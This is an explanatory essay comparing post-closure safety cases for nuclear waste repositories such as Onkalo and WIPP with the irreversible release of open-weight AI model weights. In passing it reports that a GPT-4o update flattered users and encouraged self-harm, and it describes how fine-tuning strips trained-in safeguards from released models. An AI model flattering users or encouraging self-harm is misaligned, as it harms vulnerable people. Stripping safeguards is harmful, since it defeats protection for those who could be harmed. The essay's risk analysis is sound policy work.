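# How sealed radioactive waste repositories differ from released AI model weights

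## What a sealed repository and a released model have in common

A repository is a facility, usually deep underground, where an operator places radioactive waste with no intention of retrieving it. An open-weight AI model is a file of numbers that a developer has published so that anyone can download, run and change it. Their one relevant similarity is that after a certain day nobody can rely on the operator or the developer to keep them safe, so any argument for their safety has to be complete before that day.

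### Closing a repository

Radioactive waste comes from power plants, hospitals, laboratories and military programmes, and it ranges from slightly contaminated rubble to spent reactor fuel. In its 2011 safety requirements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls for deeper disposal of more hazardous waste. Low-level waste can go into trenches or vaults within a few tens of metres of the surface. Spent fuel and other high-level waste belong in tunnels, vaults or silos at least a few hundred metres down, in a geological formation that is stable over the long term. Several barriers prevent or delay harm from the waste: its solid form, the canister, a packing of clay or similar material, and the surrounding rock.

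Work on a waste repository takes decades. The Finnish company Posiva received a construction licence for its spent-fuel repository in 2015 and applied in 2021 for an operating licence that would run to the end of 2070, according to NEI Magazine's *Posiva repository clears safety review*. Throughout that time, staff on site can monitor the repository, make repairs and, if something goes wrong, take waste back out.

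Closure ends this period. The *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (1997) defines closure as the completion of all operations after the waste is in place, including the last engineering work needed to make the facility safe in the long term. Under the IAEA's definition, the post-closure period begins once every engineered barrier is in place, the surface buildings are out of service and the facility has its final shape. Safety then comes mainly from passive features, which work without anyone attending to them. Institutional control, which depends on people and organisations (guards, land-use rules, markers, archives), can add protection, and shallow facilities need it for a while. Eventually the regulator ends the licence.

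This arrangement is legally based on a duty to people not yet born. Under Article 4 of the treaty, states must "aim to avoid imposing undue burdens on future generations" and must strive to avoid actions with foreseeable effects on those generations greater than those permitted for the current one. The IAEA turns this soft wording into a design rule that an operator must secure safety by passive means "to the fullest extent possible" and minimise the need for anyone to act after closure. The IAEA's standards bind states only in operations that the agency assists, but states can use them as a reference for national rules.

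One reason for the rule is fairness, since those who produced the waste should dispose of it and not pass the responsibility on. The other is reliability, because the IAEA observes that the cumulative probability of failure rises gradually for any safety measure that needs continued action. Suppose, for illustration, that guards, fences and records together have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of failing permanently. The chance that they still work after *n* years is 0.999 to the power *n*, or about 90% after a century, 37% after a thousand years and less than 0.01% after ten thousand, and spent fuel stays dangerous for longer than that.

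### The argument before closure

The operator meets this demand with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For repositories, the reference text is the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013). It defines the safety case as a formal body of evidence, analysis and argument meant to "quantify and substantiate a claim that the repository will be safe". The definition in the agency's earlier brochure, *Post-closure Safety Case for Geological Repositories* (2004), includes the condition that the repository must be safe even after the time when anyone can count on active control. The brochure also explains that this is harder than other nuclear safety work because there is little chance to monitor or correct the repository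 after closure, and the period in question is extremely long.

A post-closure safety case begins with a safety strategy, which covers how the organisation will manage the project, choose and design the site, and assess the result. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency advises operators to prefer rock and materials that scientists understand well, and to combine barriers that work in different ways. If a canister leaks earlier than expected, chemical reactions and slow groundwater should still hold back the radioactivity.

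The system description comes next. It covers the inventory (the amount and kind of hazardous material that goes in), the site, each barrier and its purpose, and the scientific data and computer models used in the analysis.

The safety assessment then models this system under a range of possible futures to estimate how much radiation could reach people, a calculation engineers often call a performance assessment. The agency cites a recommended limit of 0.3 millisieverts a year if the repository evolves as designers expect, and a risk of one in 100,000 a year for less likely events. It treats the calculated doses as indicators of the repository's performance and warns against reading them as predictions of anyone's health, because nobody knows how people will live in the far future.

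Last, the authors bring the evidence together in a statement of confidence. They explain why they think the project should go on to its next step, which questions remain open, and how they will deal with them. Regulators and the public decide for themselves whether they share that confidence.

Operators write a rough safety case while they are still looking at sites and revise it for each later decision, so the final version builds on decades of earlier ones. Until final closure, they can still change the design, abandon the site or retrieve the waste.

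### What a developer gives up with the weights

Running an AI model is a very large calculation, and the model's weights are the numbers in that calculation that the developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights.

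Once a model's weights are published, anyone can fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Fine-tuning can add abilities or remove safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. What happens to a safeguard on release depends on where it is. Some safeguards are outside the model, such as filters on the developer's servers that screen requests and answers, checks on who the customer is, and staff who look for misuse and close accounts. Others are inside the model, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests, or a lack of knowledge about a subject that the developer kept out of the training data.

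*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to safeguards once a model's weights are released. A developer can ship a filter alongside the weights, but a user can leave it switched off. Safeguards built into the model come with the weights, so removing them takes some work, though often not much. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and even well-meant fine-tuning can bring harmful behaviour back. Casper and colleagues conclude that, with enough data and effort, a user can undo the safeguards of any model. Tamper resistance is therefore a measure of how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard from a model whose weights one holds.

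The developer cannot take the file back either. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could make such a model harder to find by no longer offering it, but people would keep running and sharing existing copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also notes that a developer cannot ensure that every copy receives a safety update.

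There is little dispute that a model's weights cannot be recalled once released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest because the risks cross borders and cannot be reversed. People disagree about what follows from this, since openness also has benefits. It spreads power over the technology more widely and lets outsiders study models close to the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) without the developer's permission.

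### Safety cases for frontier AI

The idea that AI developers should write safety cases gained support in 2024. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, took the concept from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divided it into four components. A developer states the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, argues that the system meets them, supports those arguments with evidence, and specifies the scope within which the safety case holds. The default assumption is that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

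Their worked sketch is instructive for open weights because it concerns the opposite kind of release. Anyone with a free account can use the imagined model through an interface, while an AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspicious use to staff. The risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to do such harm, even after a year's progress in prompting and in the software around the model, plus some further training. Once improvements have used up that buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

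Revising a safety case helps only if the developer can still act on the new one. If the safety case for a closed model fails, the developer can restrict access or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can write a second case, and even conclude that the model is no longer safe, but can't recall the copies. The safety case for an open release therefore has to hold for as long as the weights are useful to anyone.

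By 2026 safety cases were well established in AI policy but contested in engineering. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety frameworks, that the UK AI Security Institute has made them a research agenda, and that major international reports recommend them. They also think much of this work uses the name without the method. In established practice, which goes back to the British nuclear industry in 1965, engineers build the case from the start of development and maintain it until decommissioning. AI developers tend to test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that not crashing in testing is only part of the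 argument.

The criticism is especially serious for open weights. Half of what these engineers ask for is upkeep of the case after deployment, which can't change a copy that somebody else holds. Only the other half, the choice of training data and training methods before release, can affect that copy, and they find this half neglected.

### The analogy and its place among nuclear analogies

In the strongest form of the analogy, an organisation deliberately gives up control, on a date it chooses, over something that could harm people who had no part in the decision. Until then it can test, redesign, postpone or cancel the project. Afterwards, the only dependable protection is what it built in. The organisation therefore has to show in advance that the thing is safe, and it may count only protection that works without anyone maintaining it. If the IAEA's rule on passive safety were applied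 to a model, the developer could not count any server-side filters. It could count trained-in safeguards, but only for as much protection as they give against someone trying to remove them.

Writers on open-weight models have reached parts of this independently. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every step before release is important because release is irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for a different margin of safety for open weights, since most deployment-side protections disappear. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that developers must hold back any model they cannot release safely, which is close to the logic of a repository licence.

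A released model is harder to retrieve than buried waste, because no equipment can collect all the copies of a file. The IAEA says that "no intention of retrieving" waste does not mean that retrieval is impossible, and some countries require by law that it stay possible after closure. A later society with mining equipment could dig up the canisters.

The analogy also makes the developer's position look better than it is. The waste already exists, and the alternative to a repository is to store it under guard indefinitely, which passes the burden on. A developer who decides against publishing keeps the model on its servers with the safeguards running. The public loses the benefits of openness, but nobody inherits a hazard. The treaty defines radioactive waste as material for which no further use is foreseen, whereas people publish weights so that others will use them. Benefits and marginal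 risk both matter in a release decision in a way they do not for a repository. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools.

AI is often compared with nuclear technology, but released model weights are rarely compared with sealed waste repositories. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases and the web for studies that draw on the nuclear domain to advise on AI, and reviewed 43 of them. They cover four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The studies repeatedly discuss the Manhattan Project, the failed Baruch Plan of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy, deterrence, the IAEA as a model for an AI agency, and the regulation of power reactors.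 Hatz finds the nuclear comparison useful even where the two technologies differ, because it gives researchers a vocabulary, alerts them to past failures, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

Hatz never mentions waste disposal or repositories in the review, and no title in her reference list does. None of the search terms she gives as examples concerns waste, so she could have missed a relevant study, and some of the 43 studies may mention the subject in passing. Still, it is not one of the themes of this literature. The closest idea in it is "affirmative safety", the principle that developers must demonstrate that certain risks stay below thresholds set beforehand. Its proponents took this principle from modern nuclear regulation.

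A later paper, *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), comes somewhat closer. It recalls that early reactors had inherent weaknesses, which engineers controlled with added safety devices until accidents such as Chernobyl showed that the devices could fail. From this, it proposes building good values into a model during training instead of adding protection afterwards. The IAEA has the same preference for built-in protection in waste disposal. But a reactor has a crew for its whole working life, so the lesson does not cover what happens after the crew has left.

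Hatz also reports an objection from Sastry and colleagues, who had compared the control of AI chips with the control of uranium. They noted that the danger of spreading trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. They are right, and the objection also applies to repositories, because nobody can copy a canister of spent fuel. A repository is comparable to released weights only in the loss of control.

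### Five assumptions underneath the repository case

Repository safety cases also depend on conditions that have little to do with the loss of control. Five of these conditions, taken from different parts of the two agencies' guidance, may not hold for a released model.

The IAEA does not expect a disposal facility to contain its waste forever, and considers this acceptable because the waste becomes less hazardous as it decays. Model weights do not decay, and people may become able to do more with them over time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, lists as one risk of open models that later improvements can take a system well beyond what its developer saw in the original safety tests. The relevant quantity is extractable capability, the most that a determined user can get a model to do after modifying it and adding tools.

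A repository's setting changes slowly. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency wants sites where groundwater, chemistry and mechanical stability are unlikely to change much over the relevant period, and where surface events, including climate change, hardly affect the waste. A model's setting consists of other models, the tools people attach to it and the defences of possible victims. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the most advanced closed models by six months to a year. A large part of a model's setting therefore changes in about that time.

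Designers of radioactive waste repositories plan mainly for inadvertent human intrusion, in which people break into a repository without knowing it is there, typically by drilling. They reduce the odds of this by choosing rock without scarce resources. They also try to make deliberate entry difficult where practicable, but they do not build their assessment around it. An assessment of open weights has to focus on deliberate tampering, because the person who strips out a safeguard knows what it is and wants it gone.

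A sealed repository is one object in one known place. The IAEA requires each assessment to be specific to its site, because a natural environment, unlike an engineered system, cannot be standardised. A published model has no single site, because it exists in many copies and in modified versions that pass through several hands and jurisdictions. Casper and colleagues describe how hard it is for researchers even to track where those versions go and what people do with them.

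The fifth assumption, an openly adopted convention, is that future technology can be treated as the same as today's. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency accepts that no amount of modelling or testing will reveal how later societies will live or what tools they will have. Regulators and operators therefore agree on a stylised scenario, a simplified future fixed in advance, and assess the repository against present-day habits and techniques. This gives everyone the same basis for assessment and avoids a dispute that nobody could settle. For a released model, however, new techniques are one of the main ways the danger could increase, and some may arrive within months of release.

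## A spent-fuel repository in old rock, where the hazard decays

In October 2026 the Finnish government granted Posiva the world's first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository, Onkalo. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) gives Onkalo's capacity as 6,500 tonnes of uranium, in about 3,300 canisters. The regulator, STUK, still has to inspect the plant before Posiva can place the first canister. Posiva expects to place canisters until the 2120s and then fill and close the tunnels, after which the Finnish state takes over responsibility for the fuel. Sweden approved a repository of the same type, at Forsmark, in 2022.

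The safety case for this Nordic design depends on a hazard that shrinks with time and rock that hardly changes, neither of which applies to released model weights.

### Canister, clay and rock

Posiva seals the fuel in canisters above ground. Each canister has a cast-iron insert to bear the mechanical load and a copper shell, five centimetres thick, to resist corrosion. The canister then goes into a hole in the floor of a tunnel more than 400 metres down. The first of these holes, which Posiva drilled in August 2026, is 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide, according to Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026). Bentonite, a clay that swells as it takes up water, fills the space between canister and rock. More clay fills the tunnel, and a concrete plug at the end holds it in place.

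The copper is the main barrier. Wallace (2025), in *Rock solid?*, a critical review of the science for Greenpeace Switzerland, reports that the Swedish safety case assumes the canisters will contain the fuel for 100,000 years. The French design uses steel canisters, which typically have a design life of about 1,000 years, so it relies much more on the surrounding clay rock.

In the Nordic design, clay protects the copper canister by swelling when wet, which stops groundwater from flowing past it. Sulphide, the substance most likely to corrode copper at that depth, can then reach the canister only by slow diffusion. Groundwater may eventually erode the clay, but Strömberg, Calota and colleagues (2023) expect it to take a large part of 100,000 years to open a flow path through the clay in any of the deposition holes. *Assessment of canister degradation for the encapsulation of spent nuclear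 fuel*, their paper, summarises the work of the Swedish regulator, SSM, on the Forsmark application.

The rock separates people from the waste for the whole period the safety case covers, and it keeps the chemistry around the canister stable. It would also slow any radioactive material that escaped, though in some safety cases for fractured hard rock the canisters last so long that this is never needed.

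To find out how much depends on the copper, SSM had consultants calculate what would happen if all 6,000 Swedish canisters failed on the day of closure. The most exposed people living nearby would receive at most about 1 millisievert a year, close to natural background radiation. At the usual conversion of about 7% risk per sievert, that dose carries roughly seventy times the risk SSM allows, since the yearly risk of harm to the most exposed group must stay below one in a million. The repository therefore needs working canisters to meet the legal limit, but their complete failure would not be a catastrophe.

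### The decay law and the uranium-ore yardstick

A radioactive isotope loses the same fraction of its atoms in every equal stretch of time. The half-life is the time in which half of them decay, which gives the formula

remaining activity = initial activity × 2^(−t/half-life)

where *t* is the time that has passed. Caesium-137, a strong source of penetrating radiation in young spent fuel, has a half-life of 30 years. After 300 years it has gone through ten half-lives, and 2^(−10) is 1/1,024, so about a thousandth is left. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,100 years and has hardly changed by then. After 100,000 years it has gone through 4.15 half-lives, and 2^(−4.15) is about 0.06, so 6% is left.

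| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 300 years | Left after 10,000 years | Left after 100,000 years | Left after 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | 30 years | 0.1% | practically none | practically none | practically none |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,100 years | 99% | 75% | 6% | practically none |
| Uranium-238 | 4.5 billion years | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

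Spent fuel contains many isotopes, and decay creates more, so its total activity is the sum of many such curves. The sum falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, which is why early containment matters most. Jarkko Kyllönen, who assessed Onkalo's risks for STUK, said in AFP's *In Finland, radioactive spent nuclear fuel soon to be buried underground* (2026) that the first 10,000 years are the critical period for keeping the canisters intact.

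The formula has no term for climate, politics or technology. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Considering Timescales in the Post-closure Safety of Geological Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2009) rules out precise long-term predictions about any aspect of a repository except possibly its radioactive inventory. The agency adds a small caution even about the inventory, because physicists had revised the half-lives of two relevant isotopes, selenium-79 and tin-126, within the previous decade.

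Lauri Parviainen, a chemist at Posiva, told AFP that after 100,000 years the fuel will be at about the same level as the uranium ore it came from. Specialists usually compare the two by radiotoxicity, the harm a material would do if people swallowed or inhaled it. The exact date depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor and how much ore is compared with each tonne of fuel.

Comparing the spent fuel with uranium ore gives the safety argument an end point. Without one, Posiva would have to choose an acceptable level of hazard and defend it for every century to come. Uranium ore was in the ground long before anyone built a reactor, and its radiotoxicity will be the same whatever people invent. If the fuel is no more radiotoxic than the ore after 100,000 years, the barriers have to guard against its extra hazard only until then.

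Ore is not harmless, however, and a repository concentrates radioactive material in a different place and chemical form from those in nature. Comparing spent fuel with ore in the ground does not show how much of either would reach people. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency itself warns that spent fuel can never be called intrinsically harmless, since some isotopes still give off dangerous radiation after a million years. Operators therefore also have to calculate doses for the distant future.

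### Extrapolating from old rock

Predictions about the barriers are less certain than predictions about decay, and they depend on geology. The bedrock at Onkalo is 1.9 billion years old, so 100,000 years is about 1/19,000 of its history. Old rock can still be full of fractures, so a site's record of uplift, erosion, earthquakes and volcanism is better evidence of stability than its age. Some sites have records of stability spanning tens or hundreds of millions of years, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency accepts this as support for assuming that they will stay stable.

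Supporters of disposal also point to natural analogues, sites where radioactive material has been in rock for far longer than any laboratory test could run. At Cigar Lake in Canada, a rich uranium deposit has stayed largely in place for millions of years. At Oklo in Gabon, uranium ore sustained a nuclear chain reaction about two billion years ago, and uranium and fission products are still there.

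Wallace doubts that we can learn much about a repository from these places. Nobody dug several square kilometres of tunnels through them or filled them with waste giving off tens of thousands of kilowatts of heat per square kilometre. She is right that the analogues cannot validate predictions about the early, hot period, when the engineered parts are under most strain. They are better evidence of how far uranium and similar elements travel later, once the rock has cooled. The sample is also biased, because geologists seldom find the deposits that dissolved.

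Ice ages are the largest change assessors expect at the Nordic sites. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency expects the climate to stay warm for another 10,000 to 20,000 years, with significant changes possible after that. A thick ice sheet would increase the groundwater pressure on the canisters. Clay and groundwater together normally exert at most about 14 megapascals, and the Swedish designers made the canister's iron insert strong enough to withstand about 50.

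Earthquakes are harder to deal with. When an ice sheet melts, the land rebounds and old faults can slip, and a slip close to a canister could shear it. Strömberg and colleagues expect this to affect only a few canisters, because a large earthquake that close to the site happens perhaps once in about 100,000 years. Wallace calls claims that the Nordic repositories would withstand future earthquakes and glaciations highly speculative, and cites newer work suggesting that an ice sheet can disturb faults some distance away. Kyllönen names earthquakes in future ice ages and corrosion of the copper as the two main long-term risks at Onkalo.

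Uncertainty generally grows the further ahead one looks, but faster for some things than for others. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, assessors can predict the host rock and the engineered barriers furthest into the future, followed by groundwater and then conditions at the surface. They can predict people's habits, which determine how anyone would come into contact with radioactivity, only in the very short term. A few uncertainties shrink with time. For example, heat drives water through the clay in ways that are difficult to model, but this stops once the waste has cooled.

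Countries differ on how far ahead to calculate. Sweden applies its risk limit mainly to the first 100,000 years. In Finland, STUK looked at least that far ahead and up to a million years, according to Nuclear News' *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026). Hungary asks for proof of stable rock over at least 10,000 years. The United States first set a limit of 10,000 years for its planned repository at Yucca Mountain, but a court struck it down because the government had not justified leaving out the time when the dose would peak. The US Environmental Protection Agency then proposed a million years, and admitted that it had "struggled to reconcile" confidence in projections with fairness between generations.

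The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Consideration of Timescales in Post-closure Safety of Geological Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2006) explains that regulators who set numerical limits often give the numbers less weight for later periods and ask for other kinds of evidence. They can do this partly because the waste decays. Less is known about the repository after 100,000 years than after 1,000, but the waste is also much less hazardous by then. The agency says the falling hazard only partly offsets the growing uncertainty.

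### Where the hazard grows

Some nuclear waste becomes more dangerous over time. Depleted uranium, which is left over after an enrichment plant extracts much of the uranium-235 for fuel, is almost entirely uranium-238. It is only weakly radioactive when fresh, because earlier processing removed the radium and other decay products that had built up in the ore. These products build up again as the uranium-238, which decays too slowly to diminish noticeably, produces a chain that includes uranium-234, thorium-230 and radium-226, which decays into radon gas.

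The same mathematics describes the build-up. Uranium-234 has a half-life of about 245,000 years, so the share of the missing uranium-234 that has returned after *t* years is 1 − 2^(−t/245,000). About a quarter has returned after 100,000 years and 94% after a million. The later members of the chain build up later still, and the hazard keeps rising for a million years or more.

The activity of depleted uranium stops rising once each decay product decays as fast as it forms, at about the level of the same amount of uranium in old ore. An operator can calculate the rise and the peak before closure and bury the material deep enough for the peak. Depleted uranium is therefore a counterexample to the general claim that radioactive waste becomes safer with time. Toxic metals such as lead don't become safer either, because they have no half-life and stay equally poisonous forever. A safety case can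 still cover a hazard that rises or stays level, as long as someone can calculate its course in advance.

### The dispute over copper

Decay only helps if the barriers hold for long enough, and critics have concentrated on the copper. In 1986 the Swedish scientist Gunnar Hultquist measured hydrogen building up above copper in oxygen-free water. This suggested that water alone could corrode the metal, which designers had assumed was impossible. Wallace cites a 2024 review that found no definitive, reproducible experiment on either side and concluded that nobody can yet rule the reaction out. She lists other ways the copper could fail early, including pitting and attack by sulphide-producing bacteria. She also argues that the barriers do not fail independently, since gas from corroding metal, for example, could damage the clay.

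Strömberg and colleagues had answered the main arguments about copper two years earlier, after independent researchers and environmental groups raised them during the Swedish licensing. They accept that water can turn copper into ordinary copper oxide, but the reaction stops when the hydrogen pressure reaches about a billionth of a bar. The critics proposed that the reaction forms a different product, which would let corrosion continue up to a hydrogen pressure a million times higher, but nobody has isolated that product. The slow movement of substances through clay and rock would also limit any such reaction. In a 20-year field test, copper had corroded about as much as in similar tests that lasted a few years, which suggests that oxygen trapped at the start caused most of the corrosion.

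The regulator also tested how much the dispute over corrosion matters. Consultants assumed that groundwater had substantially eroded the clay in every hole and that sulphide stayed at a fixed high concentration. In their calculation, only a handful of the 6,000 canisters had failed after a million years. This is a good reply to the claim that corrosion would ruin the repository. It is a weaker reply to Wallace's point about interaction, because neither this calculation nor the earlier one lets the copper, clay and rock fail together. This one removes the clay but keeps the rock, while the earlier one removes only the copper.

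Strömberg and colleagues found it difficult to put a limit on stress corrosion cracking, in which tension and chemical attack combine, and they recommended further tests of how radiation affects the actual grade of copper used. They found no compelling case for much shorter canister lifetimes, but expect that new problems could still turn up. To allow for this, Finland requires Posiva to submit an updated long-term safety justification within ten years of receiving its licence, when most of the canisters will still be above ground.

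The evidence so far favors the regulators' position on copper. But even if Wallace were right, the fuel in a leaking canister would keep decaying at the same rate.

### Weights have no half-life

A file of model weights does not decay as radioactive caesium does. In this respect it is more like lead, which is stable. The disks and tapes that store it wear out, but a copy made before they fail is exact, and a computer can check it digit by digit. In the decay formula, the file's half-life would be infinite, so 100% would remain at any date.

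Copies of released model weights also multiply. Suppose that each year people delete a fraction *d* of existing copies and make *c* new ones per copy. The number of copies then changes roughly as e^((c−d)t), where *t* is in years, so it falls only while *d* exceeds *c*. An isotope's radiation halves when half its atoms have decayed, but deleting half the copies of a model would bring little safety, because the rest work as well as before and a determined user needs only one. If a thousand people each hold a copy, and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it within ten years, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%.

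Nobody knows where all the copies of a released model's weights are. Posiva has to preserve the essential records of what it buried and hand them to the state, and Finnish geologists could spend decades studying one site because the waste will stay there. A developer that publishes weights cannot study the places where they will end up. It also has no long record to extrapolate from, because highly capable open-weight models have existed for only a few years, and both the models and their uses have changed repeatedly in that time.

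The largest difference is what determines the hazard. A gram of plutonium is equally toxic whoever holds it, but a model does nothing until somebody runs it. The harm it can do then depends on what that person wants, what tools and computing power they have, and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A model's ability to exploit a certain software flaw threatens only systems that still have the flaw. The same file can therefore become more or less dangerous over time.

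For many uses, a released model also becomes less hazardous over time, as better models appear, most users switch to them, and defenders get them too. For some kinds of cyberattack, this may be the main effect. But the decline depends on what people do, so it has no half-life that a developer could put into a formula before release. The decline is also only relative to other models. A model that could guide someone through making a poison can still do so ten years later, unless the ingredients have become harder to get.

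Released model weights have no equivalent of uranium ore, which provides a fixed baseline for judging the hazard of spent fuel. The natural measure for a model is marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available, but that baseline shifts with every new release.

### What a delay achieves

Most of the barriers in a repository work by delaying the release of radioactive material while it decays. If clay holds back caesium-137 for 300 years, 99.9% of it decays in that time. A canister that fails after 100,000 years contains 6% of its original plutonium-239, compared with 75% if it fails after 10,000 years. This decay requires no human action, and engineers can calculate its benefit beforehand and include it in the safety case.

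A developer can delay too, by publishing later or by training the model with safeguards that take an attacker some weeks to remove. Either way, the model is as capable after the delay as it was before. Postponing harm is worth something, but the delay reduces harm only if other people use the time. Software companies can repair flaws, suppliers can check more carefully who orders dangerous materials, and health services can prepare for outbreaks. Attackers also benefit from the time, because their tools improve and computing gets cheaper, so a year in which defenders do nothing could leave the world worse prepared.

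The IAEA's rule on passive safety would let a developer count defences in place on the day of release, such as a flaw already fixed in the affected systems, but not fixes that others still have to make.

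## The drilling rule at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The safety case for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) depends almost entirely on assumptions about people, whereas the case for the Nordic repositories depends mostly on rock, copper and decay, and hardly at all on people. WIPP lies in a bed of salt about 640 metres below ground near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It takes transuranic waste from the American nuclear weapons programme, such as tools, clothing and sludge contaminated with plutonium and similar elements heavier than uranium. The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs the site and received the first waste there in March 1999. According to DOE's *Supplement Analysis for the Proposed Action to Excavate and Use Additional Disposal* (2026), WIPP was about 43% full in March 2024. DOE now proposes to excavate seven more disposal areas, called panels, and to keep filling the site until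 about 2083.

Water does not flow through the salt, so nothing carries the waste away. *Influencing Future Exploratory Drilling Rates*, by two DOE staff members and a consultant (Van Luik, Patterson and Kirkes), puts releases at "essentially zero" for the 10,000 years the regulations cover, as long as nobody breaks in. In its most recent full assessment, from 2019, DOE also found no releases from an undisturbed repository. Every release in the calculation therefore begins with somebody drilling into the repository.

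Drilling at WIPP is also quite likely. The site is in the Delaware Basin, part of the oil-rich Permian Basin, and has drilling platforms on several sides. An industry report that Van Luik and his co-authors cite suggests substantial oil and gas lie under the repository itself.

### What the regulation fixes in advance

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether WIPP complies with the disposal standards and periodically reviews that decision while the site is open. Its drilling rule, 40 CFR 194.33, dates from 1996. The rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Consideration of drilling events in performance assessments* (2006), settles several questions about the next 10,000 years that research could not answer.

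The rule requires DOE to assume that the most severe human intrusion is "inadvertent and intermittent intrusion by drilling for resources". The resource can be oil, gas, potash or anything else in the ground, except the waste itself and the barriers around it. The assessment therefore assumes that anyone who drills into the waste was looking for something else.

DOE must also assume that boreholes occur at random places in the basin and at random times. To estimate how often people will drill, it counts the deep boreholes drilled there for each resource over the previous 100 years and adds up the rates. A borehole is deep if it reaches at least the depth of the repository, now 2,104 feet. The rule also covers shallower holes, but DOE argued that they have little effect and EPA agreed to leave them out.

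Finally, the regulation requires DOE to assume that drilling technology stays the same. Future drillers use the same fluids, hole diameters and depths as drillers in the basin at the time of the application, and they plug the same share of their holes. DOE does not have to analyse how a company extracts the oil after drilling. The only change DOE must assume is that natural processes alter how easily fluid moves through the hole.

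A dispute over air drilling shows how the freeze works in practice. Drillers usually flush rock chips out of a hole with water or mud, but a few use compressed air. After the first application, in 1996, critics objected that DOE had ignored air drilling, even though companies already used it in the basin and it could cause substantially larger releases. According to DOE's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2024), DOE responded by checking the files of 3,349 wells in the New Mexico part of the basin. It found seven, or about 0.2%, where drillers had used air to drill through the salt at repository depth. DOE also said that rules protecting the local potash mines require drillers to use saturated brine in the salt. EPA decided in 1998 that DOE could leave air drilling out.

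DOE's answer is convincing as a description of current practice. The regulation does not require a forecast, and the answer would be a weak one, since nobody knows whether a rule made for potash miners will last a century.

In 1996, DOE reported that companies seldom drilled horizontally in the basin because it cost too much. By 2023, 95% of the rigs running in the Permian Basin were drilling horizontally, and all 29 wells that companies completed near WIPP in the year to August 2023 had horizontal sections. The assumption that drilling practice would stay the same was badly out of date within 27 years. This made little difference to the waste, because the wells still pass through the salt more or less vertically and turn sideways in the oil-bearing rock, thousands of feet below the repository.

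DOE also has to write a new description of drilling practice for each application, so while the site is open, each description applies for no more than a few years. After closure there will be no more applications, and the last description will apply for the remaining 10,000 years.

### Counting the boreholes

The calculation of the drilling rate is simple:

rate = deep boreholes in the past 100 years × 10,000 years / (23,102.1 km² × 100 years)

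The area is the Delaware Basin's, and the result is the number of boreholes per square kilometre that would be drilled over 10,000 years if drilling continued at its average pace. In 1996 DOE counted 10,804 deep boreholes, which gives 46.8 per square kilometre.

| Year of count | Deep boreholes | Rate per km² per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 10,804 | 46.8 |
| 2002 | 12,139 | 52.5 |
| 2007 | 13,520 | 58.5 |
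| 2012 | 15,558 | 67.3 |
| 2019 | 24,408 | 105.7 |
| 2023 | 33,737 | 141.6 (revised formula) |

DOE used the figures from 2002, 2007 and 2012 in its applications of 2004, 2009 and 2014, so each figure was about two years old when EPA received it. The lag made little difference at first, but by August 2014 the rate had reached 77.6, 15% more than the figure in that year's application. According to a review by EPA (2025), the rate for 2024 was 153.4, more than three times the original value.

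EPA had the formula revised because DOE was treating every well of unknown depth as shallow until its paperwork arrived, which made the drilling rate look lower than it was. DOE now counts a proportion of those wells as deep. The revision explains little of the increase since 1996, because the rate is 146 with all 33,737 boreholes counted and about 141.5 without the 1,040 wells whose paperwork is incomplete.

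Most of the rise comes from a drilling boom, and the 100-year average understates its size. Companies completed 1,174 deep wells in the basin in the year to August 2023. At that pace, 10,000 years of drilling would leave about 508 boreholes per square kilometre, more than three times the official rate. Each boom year added to the average replaces a year from a century ago, when there was little drilling, so DOE expects the rate to keep rising for many more years.

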